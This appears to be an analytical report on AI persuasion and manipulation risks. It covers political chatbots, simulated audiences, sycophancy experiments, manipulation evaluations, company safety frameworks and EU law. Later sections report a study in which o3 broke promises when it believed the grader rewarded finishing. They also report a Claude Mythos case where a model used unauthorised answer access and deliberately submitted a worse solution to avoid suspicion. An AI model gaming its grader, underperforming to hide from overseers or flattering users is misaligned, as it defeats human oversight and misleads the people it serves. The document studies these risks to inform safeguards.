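One weak step limits the effect of a whole persuasion attempt. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If the conversations change the votes of 3% of those 17,000 people, and a third of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains 170 votes. Choosing each reply by its predicted effect made the open Llama models about a third more persuasive, which would add about 55 votes here, while doubling the reply rate would add 170.

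Prediction might therefore help a manipulator more with getting attention than with choosing arguments. The small model that Jung and An trained on Upworthy's tests was good at picking the headline that attracted more clicks. But a better first line wouldn't help with the many people who ignore every message from an unknown number.

Forecasts are also less useful to an actor with plenty of feedback than to a group that has to keep its testing secret. A platform that can watch a million people use two versions of a page doesn't need a simulated audience to choose between them.

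### Few people talk to political chatbots

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their experiments. In the first, 5,150 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting a pro-immigration policy, or talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. The teacher's video and both versions of the chatbot were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later.

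Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can expand ordinary campaigning much more easily than it can find more people willing to talk to a chatbot. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, although the risk would grow as more people used them.

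Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers seven newer ones, which changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. If conversations became twice as persuasive at the same price, the cost per voter would fall to between $24 and $38, but the campaign would still need to get people into those conversations.

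Few people talked to a chatbot at length during the 2026 US midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is at most 3,400 people for every million contacted.

People can also go to a chatbot themselves, but only 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the election (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Most of these questions were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, and few were about whom to vote for.

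A chatbot could still persuade people when they ask it factual questions, since information is one of the most effective ways to change opinions. But the chatbot's developers would be best placed to exploit this, rather than a campaign that has to send unsolicited texts.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks getting attention is difficult and shifting an established view is harder still. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study may not hold their opinions very strongly, and that they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

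### Effects too small to see

Tadepalli also looks for signs of persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had caused a large late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

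That is good evidence against a large late swing, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. At the $200 per extra vote that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues assumed, $187 million would have gained about 935,000 votes, less than 1% of the vote in an election with more than 100 million voters. The final polls would already reflect any earlier changes of mind. The money also went on advertisements, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion through conversation.

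A covert operation would be even harder to detect. Suppose it reaches a million people who are evenly split on an issue and changes the minds of 1,000 of them. Researchers couldn't reliably detect that 0.1-percentage-point difference even if they surveyed everyone who saw the material. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 3.9 million people who had seen the material and as many who hadn't.

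The calculation would be the same if the operation had changed nobody's mind, so it is a reason to be uncertain about hidden influence rather than to believe in it. Investigators can still check the earlier steps, such as whether real people saw, replied to or shared the material.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich posted arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments in a similar task, it ranked at about the 78th percentile.

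The accounts' comments also included lies, with one account posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Ordinary studies may therefore underestimate what an unscrupulous persuader could do with the same model. But people on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the researchers didn't have to work to get their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the limited effects seen outside studies, and estimates that AI is overall more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional.

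### Companies that sell simulated people

A persuader can now buy a simulated audience. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) compares two companies that sell them. Simile builds detailed digital twins from long interviews, while Aaru uses public and licensed data to simulate large populations quickly.

Joon Sung Park, who led the study of digital twins based on two-hour interviews, also leads the company Simile. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026). In August it raised more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Its stated mission is "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly", according to Daily Research News Online's *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026). In Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, one of Simile's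 investors suggests using it for political as well as business decisions.

Much of the work so far is ordinary market research. Huxiu reports that Simile built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy company CVS to help it get more patients to take their medicines as prescribed. Aaru has worked with McDonald's and the consultancy EY. Aaru repeated a complex EY survey in one day, with results close to the original. This tested how well it could predict survey answers, not the effects of interventions, and the industry has no common standard for checking either kind of prediction.

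Aaru faced a public test in the 2024 US presidential election. It used census and other data to create thousands of simulated voters, each with hundreds of personality traits, and fed them the kind of news such people might read (Chua, 2024, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*). About two months before the vote, it predicted Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, according to Semafor's *No people, no problem*. Its final forecast had Harris narrowly winning the Electoral College.

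Donald Trump won the 2024 US election, and Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that Aaru got most of its predictions wrong. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink replied that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the forecast was within the margin of error. Many human polls missed too, and a single call in a close race, right or wrong, is weak evidence about whether a method works.

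Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a later test with more races, which used a version of GPT-6 to simulate voters in 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote. The simulation predicted the margin between the parties with a root mean squared error of 8.3 points and got 9 of the 14 winners right. Polling averages from the same day had an error of 6.4 points and got 10 right. Both overestimated support for Republicans. Without that bias, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so the simulation was only slightly worse than the polls at predicting how the margins differed between races.

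Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Its simulated voters correctly showed which groups leaned towards which party but understated the differences between groups, whereas the simulations in the Pew study exaggerated them. A buyer therefore can't assume that simulations always err in the same direction.

### A campaign that tests messages on simulated voters

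There is fairly good evidence that a campaign could gain something from simulated voters, because GPT-4 could rank messages better than chance and much more cheaply than a trial on people. Campaigns are also interested in the method. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli discusses a study of when political parties can use AI-simulated focus groups.

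But the evidence that such a ranking would help a campaign win votes is weak. Similar drafts are hard to rank, and in the Senate test the simulated voters were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These groups include many of the voters a campaign most wants to reach.

Text-message chatbots may give campaigns better feedback. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's way of speaking and collect voters' replies, which campaigns can use to shape later messages. With enough replies, a campaign could train a model on its own audience, as Jung and An did with headlines. But the few people who reply to political texts are unlikely to be typical voters, so a model trained on their replies might predict other voters' responses poorly.

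Testing messages is a normal part of politics, and an honest campaign that does it more cheaply isn't manipulating anyone. A forecast makes manipulation worse when it leads a campaign to choose a misleading message over an honest one. It would be worrying if simulated voters repeatedly picked better advertisements than experienced staff in live campaigns, especially if the advertisements they picked were often false. A sharp rise in the share of voters who reply to chatbots would also matter, because the campaign could then reach many more people with its better messages.

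### An influence operation that tests content in secret

A forecast has the clearest advantage over a human trial when an operation wants to test messages in secret. The operation could use an open-weight model to rank harmful posts, as GPT-4 did with anti-vaccination posts, and run it on its own computers, where no AI company could monitor it. Open-weight models also did well on the archive of 70 survey experiments.

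Known influence operations have mostly failed to find an audience, so more persuasive posts would have done little for them. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

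That report is from 2024, before there were models that beat expert debaters. It also covers only the operations OpenAI caught, and the ones it missed may be more skilful. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they persuaded anyone. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

The people running a covert operation also have trouble learning from its results. They can count views and shares, but they can't easily find out whether readers changed their minds or skipped a vaccination. So they may keep trusting a wrong forecast, and they can't use their simulated audience to correct it.

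The danger would be greater if an operation already had a large, trusting audience, such as the followers of popular accounts or an established community. Forecasts would then help with what it most needed, which is choosing what to post. Investigators should worry more about how many real people share an operation's posts than about how many posts it publishes. Records showing that an operation had used a model to rank its material would be direct evidence of this threat, and researchers could use them to check whether the top-ranked posts spread further.

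### A product that learns from its users' reactions

A chatbot's users give it their attention willingly and return often, so its developer doesn't have to struggle for attention, which is where most propaganda fails. The developer gets constant feedback from ratings and repeat visits, and can use it to train the model to produce whatever people like. This doesn't require explicit forecasts of how people will respond, and nobody involved has to intend harm.

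One possible result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or approve of what they have done, even when it shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all from writers whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

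They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

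People nevertheless rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, participants trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement, so telling the model to sound more neutral probably wouldn't solve the problem.

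Part of the measured effect may come from criticism rather than flattery, because the AI in the comparison group disapproved of what the person had done. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They mostly measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so we don't know how many friendships or marriages suffered.

The experiments show that users reward sycophancy, but they didn't include training a model on users' satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues argue that such training has probably already made models more sycophantic. To test this, a developer could train versions of one model on different signals, such as immediate ratings and how satisfied people are a month later, and compare how often each version approves of bad behaviour. Developers have the data for this, but outsiders generally don't.

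Persuasive language alone is a poor warning sign. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models and found a persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they examined. By the same criteria, 63.4% of popular human replies on Reddit contained one. Their list of techniques includes logical argument, the most common one in the models' replies, so a doctor who gives good reasons for taking a medicine would also count.

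This scenario has better support than the two political ones, because companies already have the audience and the feedback, and the experiments found a change in people's judgement. The least certain part is whether the effect lasts. There would be more reason for concern if long-term studies found that regular users become less willing to admit fault, or if a company kept a more sycophantic version after finding in its own tests that it harms users but brings them back more often.

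### An AI system that predicts what its evaluators will accept

An AI system could also learn to predict the people and programs that judge its work. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do the task well or to predict what the grader will score highly, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

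In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

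| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on the preferences it attributed to the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed much less during training when the conflict was between two other parties. This suggests that the model was becoming more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than just better at following whatever it had read.

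These models were unreleased, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers also planted the beliefs, and the promise-breaking figures come from one kind of task. A bigger weakness in the argument is that pleasing a grader differs from manipulating a person. The model acted on what it believed a grader would reward, but it didn't have to persuade a manager to do anything. Nor did any of the forecasting studies described earlier ask a model to predict its own evaluators.

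There is some evidence of a model anticipating human suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model used a prediction about its overseers to hide its access from them, though a single case can't show how common such behaviour is.

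If a model behaves well because it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour, a high score on a safety test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is checking. Training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader rewards in that setting. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that recognised a test for this tendency to seek the grader's reward, and sided with the user because they predicted the grader would reward it.

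The finding would be more alarming if it appeared in released models after safety training, and with human reviewers instead of automated graders. Researchers could test for this by having a model report the same flawed work to several reviewers who differ only in what the model predicts they will accept. If it reports the flaw to the strict reviewer but leaves it out for the lenient one, it is using its predictions about people to mislead them.

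## Setting tests, limits and safeguards

A model can help spread harmful messages without writing any, as GPT-4 did when it picked out the most damaging anti-vaccination posts. Testing whether a model refuses to write propaganda would miss this, so an evaluator has to measure three things separately.

| Quantity | What the evaluator measures | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting accuracy | How well the model ranks messages by their effects on real people | Whether the model would help someone misuse the ranking |
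| Willingness to manipulate | How often the model attempts manipulation | Whether the attempts work |
| Effect on people | How much beliefs or actions change, compared with a control group | Whether the model used fair means |

One model can score very differently on these measures. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 was persuasive but mostly unwilling to mislead.

### Google's experiments on manipulation

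Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both willingness and effect in nine experiments on their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and the experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as getting participants to put more money into the riskier of two funds. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other half.

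Participants could then act on their final view, for example by signing a petition, donating or investing part of their bonus, or trying a food supplement. The researchers had made up the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so at the end.

To measure Gemini's willingness to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

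Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make Gemini more successful. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and increased petition-signing more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not significantly better at reversing views or getting people to invest. In health, it reversed more people's views than either the other version or the cards.

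The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the two versions were equally effective. Each topic had an average of about 1,100 people per condition. With groups of that size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. The tests of belief were even less sensitive, because each used only the people who had started on the relevant side.

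Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. This requires about two-thirds more participants than the usual 80% chance requires. They also recommend using an equivalence test to support any claim that a model makes no important difference.

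People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups. But Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade them. Researchers would have to vary these cues at random to find out whether they affect persuasion.

The results also varied by place and subject. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which left Gemini less room to do better and may explain part of that difference. A company that tests its model on one subject in one country therefore learns little about the risk on other subjects or in other countries.

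Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini only as the manipulator. They did not assess how much it could help someone prepare material for a separate influence campaign, the use for which forecasting would matter most.

### Willingness to promote harmful acts

It would be unethical to test on volunteers whether a model can recruit people to a terrorist group, so FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures whether models try to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gave models 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Each model was told to persuade a simulated user, and a separate model judged whether its messages tried to do so.

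Every model argued for harmless opinions when asked. When asked to argue for acts that nearly everyone would condemn, such as abduction, GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the kind of act. Claude 4 Opus was one of the more cautious models, but it still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the worst topics.

These models are now old, and the rate at which a model complies with requests to argue for extreme acts can change quickly. FAR.AI told Google about its most extreme results, and the rate for a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points lower. Evaluators should therefore repeat this kind of test for every new version of a model.

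Kowal and colleagues didn't measure whether the simulated users changed their minds, because they consider simulated beliefs too unrealistic. They also argue that attempts to persuade can matter even if most fail, since a recruiter for a violent group needs very few successes.

FAR.AI's test relies on a simulated user to keep the conversation going, which can affect how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than in conversations with people. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently. FAR.AI's figures may therefore be too high or too low for real users. Comparisons between models should be more reliable, because every model faces the same kind of simulated user.

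### Measuring what a forecast adds

An evaluator can test forecasting safely by using harmless messages. For example, the model could rank forty appeals to take more exercise, and the evaluator could then test all forty on people. This would show how accurate the ranking is, but to judge how much danger the model adds, the evaluator also has to know how well someone would have chosen among the appeals without it.

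Vaccaro and colleagues call this added ability "harmful capability uplift". They recommend comparing people who have only ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people using the AI. Uplift is the performance of people with the AI divided by the performance of people without it. For message selection, performance could be how much more persuasive the chosen messages are than randomly chosen ones.

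This ratio equals the ratio of the two correlations, by the selection formula given earlier. If campaign staff rank drafts with a correlation of 0.4 and the model raises it to 0.6, the uplift is 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of a level that would matter for safety. Even a perfect forecaster could reach that only if the staff's own correlation was 0.2 or lower.

A fivefold threshold would therefore almost never flag a forecasting model. But in the earlier example, matching the model's ranking of 100 drafts would have required surveying about 140,000 people. An evaluator should report how much money and time a forecast saves and how much secrecy it allows, as well as any improvement in the messages.

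A model that accurately predicts how people respond to appeals to exercise may not be as accurate for ethnic propaganda. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a safe task as a substitute only if results on it explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (a correlation above 0.5). This standard is modest, and researchers can check it only on tasks that are safe enough to run. Simulations have done worse on studies of race, gender and ethics, so a harmless test may well overestimate a model's accuracy on divisive subjects.

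### When simulated people can stand in for real ones

Simulated participants suffer no harm from manipulation, and a developer can rerun a simulated test on every new version of a model in an afternoon. But a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong decision about safety. For example, if a developer adds safeguards to any model that moves beliefs by more than 5 points, an estimate that is too low could leave a model above that threshold without them.

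| Error in the simulation | True effect | Simulated effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every effect | 3 | 6 | Restricts a model that met the standard |
| Finds a fifth of every effect | 15 | 3 | Releases a model that failed it |

Both errors have happened in forecasting research, the first with GPT-4 and the second with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A developer can use experiments on harmless messages to correct for a known error, but the correction will be wrong if the simulation's errors are different for manipulative messages.

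Digital twins tend to reason better than the people they represent, so a persuasion technique that exploits bad reasoning could look harmless in a simulation. Simulations also often get differences between groups wrong, which can mislead an evaluator about who is vulnerable.

A large simulated effect is a good reason to investigate further, but a small one is not enough to declare a model safe. Simulations are most useful for finding which of many conversations deserve a closer look, or for checking whether a new version of a model behaves differently from the last. They may also be the only option for material that no ethics committee would allow researchers to show people. Evaluators should report those results as rough estimates with an unknown error.

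Before releasing a model for wide use, a developer should also test it on people, using topics where a temporary change of mind does little damage. These tests are also limited, because researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had to treat small changes in belief and spending as signs of what might happen when more is at stake.

### Restricting forecasts about harmful messages

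Developers already train many models to refuse to write some harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues propose second-order safeguards, which would also restrict using a model to predict or rank the effects of such messages. Bickley suggests that protections may need to cover optimising and targeting harmful messages too.

Unlike an ordinary refusal, such a safeguard would require the developer to monitor how an account uses the model overall, because simulating an audience takes many separate requests, most of which look like market research. The developer would also have to decide which messages count as harmful. False voting dates and invented vaccine deaths are fairly clear cases. Harsh but accurate attacks on politicians are harder to classify, and a rule that covered them would restrict ordinary campaigning.

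One objection to limiting these models is that defenders need the same forecasts. Suppose a platform's fact-checkers have time to review 5% of the posts about a vaccine. If a model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the posts' true effects, the 5% it ranks as most harmful will, on average, be about 1.2 standard deviations more harmful than the average post. Without the ranking, the fact-checkers might spend their time on false posts that persuade nobody. Health agencies also need to know which rumours to answer first.

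A moderator who wants to limit the most harmful posts and a propagandist who wants to promote them could submit the same list and ask the same question, so the request may not show who is asking. Allowing forecasts only for posts that are already public wouldn't distinguish them either, because GPT-4's vaccine test used existing posts.

The proposed safeguard is to restrict these forecasts by default and allow them for legitimate users, such as moderators, health agencies and researchers. The developer would check users' identities, record what they do and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. Companies already have some of the systems this requires. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

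Requiring permission also creates problems. A large platform can easily prove what it does, but a freelance journalist or a small research group may not be able to. A government communications office might be approved and then use the forecasts for propaganda. Regular independent checks of what approved users do with the tool would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

Another objection is that open-weight models predict about as well as commercial ones, so a serious influence operation could avoid the restriction. It could also train such a model further to improve its predictions, as two research teams have done (Kolluri and colleagues; Jung and An).

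If a safeguard stops a skilled operation from using a commercial model, the operation can switch to the best open one, so it loses only the difference in performance between the two. Suppose the commercial model's predictions correlate with true effects at 0.60 and the open model's at 0.55, and the true effects of 100 drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the operation picks the draft with the highest predicted effect, switching to the open model would reduce its expected gain only from about 1.5 points to 1.4.

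The safeguard could still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run their own model, and a record of attempts would help a company investigate misuse. These benefits seem to justify a narrow restriction on clearly harmful messages, but they don't justify blocking forecasts about politics or health in general, because that would mostly harm legitimate users.

Developers that add such a safeguard should publish how often it blocks harmful rankings, requests from approved moderators, and ordinary requests from charities or health agencies. A safeguard that blocked 95% of harmful rankings would still perform poorly if it also blocked requests from a third of vaccination campaigns.

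### How companies treat manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", including one for manipulation, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

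When a model reaches this level, the company requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and an internal review before releasing the model outside the company. Possible safeguards include monitoring, user verification and action against accounts. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against model theft, because it expects harm from manipulation to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself.

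Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues alongside this threshold. But the threshold doesn't specify how many points of belief change would be substantial, so outsiders can't tell whether a given experimental result would cross it. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably.

Google DeepMind's definition also leaves out the main danger of forecasting. It covers changes in belief that happen through interactions with the model, so it excludes a model that ranks posts for someone else to publish, however accurate the ranking. The company could close this gap by extending the definition to cover help with predicting, ranking or targeting messages.

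Even then, the company might not require strong safeguards. When it assesses a release, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add less risk. This is sensible for one company, but if every developer reasons this way about a common ability, none of them will restrict it.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025, when it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. It also lists less developed risks that OpenAI said it would research, but persuasion is in neither group. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

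The change divided outside observers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly, having considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the original framework's best features. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a separate change that dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. Those tests also matter for forecasting, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at predicting people.

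For forecasting, restrictions on use have one advantage over a capability threshold. A ban on political campaigning can cover a campaign that uses a model to rank its advertisements, even if the model never talks to a voter. But the ban wouldn't cover a company that uses a model to rank misleading advertisements for a food supplement, and it relies on OpenAI noticing what the user is doing. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to measuring how well its models forecast.

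The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but set no threshold for them because the ability was not well enough understood. Anthropic's separate rules for users, as revised in 2025, prohibited voter targeting and deceptive election activity. The ban on targeting comes close to restricting prediction, though only in politics.

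An assessor should check the current text of any of these policies before relying on it. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, the latest being version 3.1. Anthropic has also revised its scaling policy since 2024.

### How European law treats manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

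Article 5 sets a much narrower standard than Akbulut and colleagues used. They count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, partly because a developer can observe attempts before releasing a model. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to connect the system to significant harm, which will often be difficult when a message changes many people's views only slightly.

It is also doubtful whether Article 5 applies to a model that only ranks messages. If a person reads the ranking and publishes the top message, an authority would have to argue that the AI system itself used the manipulative technique. The argument is stronger for a system that predicts responses, selects a message and sends it.

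Article 5 of the Act bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. But the Act's list of high-risk election systems explicitly excludes those whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools that help organise or optimise a campaign administratively. A campaign could argue that this exclusion covers a tool for ranking draft messages, although choosing what to tell voters is more than administration.

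The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks. It describes this risk as enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

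The code comes closest of all these rules to covering prediction. Targeting depends on predicting who will respond, and a model that ranks messages or identifies susceptible people could enable manipulation without talking to anyone. But the code doesn't mention forecasting treatment effects as a separate ability, so a company could test only how its model converses and still believe it had assessed the risk.

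Regulators could fix this without restricting forecasting. They could ask developers to report how well their models rank harmless messages within a single study, and how much better those rankings are than experienced people's choices. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that national AI safety institutes should register plans for sensitive experiments privately and have independent experts review the methods. Registration would prevent a company from choosing its success criterion after seeing the results, and keeping the plans private would avoid publishing a guide to dangerous abilities.

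A regulator can't know whether the gains from forecasting are growing without ranking tests, and running these on harmless messages costs little compared with experiments on manipulation. This supports requiring such reports, even though the measured gains are modest, many public models can provide them, and extra tests take money and staff away from other risks.

### If a reviewer's reactions are predictable

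Developers rely on people to approve AI systems' work, and use human ratings to train models. If a model can predict what a reviewer will accept, approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed reports. A model that submits a flawed report without considering the reviewer will get it accepted 20% of the time. Suppose instead that the model can write ten flawed versions, predict perfectly which ones this reviewer would accept, and submit one of those. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent across versions, the reviewer would accept at least one version 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The table shows how much a second, equally careful reviewer would help if both had to approve the report.

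| Reviewers | Chance that a flawed report is accepted |
|---|---|
| One, unpredictable | 20% |
| One, predictable | 89% |
| Two, one of them predictable | 18% |
| Two, both predictable | 34% |

These figures assume that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If they have the same training, see the same summary and overlook the same flaws, the second one adds little. A second reviewer who examines different evidence is more useful than one who reads the same report.

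Digital twins were poor at predicting individuals' answers to unfamiliar questions, so a profile of one reviewer might not help a model much. Reactions that most reviewers share, such as a preference for confident, well-organised explanations, are easier to predict. An automated grader may be the easiest target, since a model can learn its preferences over a long training run, as OpenAI's o3 seems to have done.

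A reviewer's favourable impression can also be misleading even when nobody has targeted the reviewer. Costello and colleagues found that people who heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard it argue against one. A developer choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the one that misled people.

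Expert reviewers can also be unreliable. Vaccaro and colleagues note that evaluators can lack relevant knowledge or have biases that make their judgements inconsistent, and that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds.

For important decisions, a developer should check an AI system's work against something other than a reviewer's opinion. For software, the developer could run new tests and read the records of what the system did. For a research summary, they could check the claims against the original sources. Assigning reviewers at random, without telling the model who they are, would also make it harder for the model to tailor its work to one person.

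Auditors can estimate how often ordinary review misses serious flaws by examining a random sample of accepted reports more thoroughly. If they check 300 reports and find no serious flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted reports have serious flaws that such an audit would detect. The sample has to be random because a model that could predict which reports the auditors would choose could behave well only on those.

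Developers also have to keep the results of some audits out of training. If they reward a model for passing every audit, it may learn to predict both the auditors and the original reviewer. But developers will want to train away any serious flaws the audits reveal, so they will need new audits afterwards.
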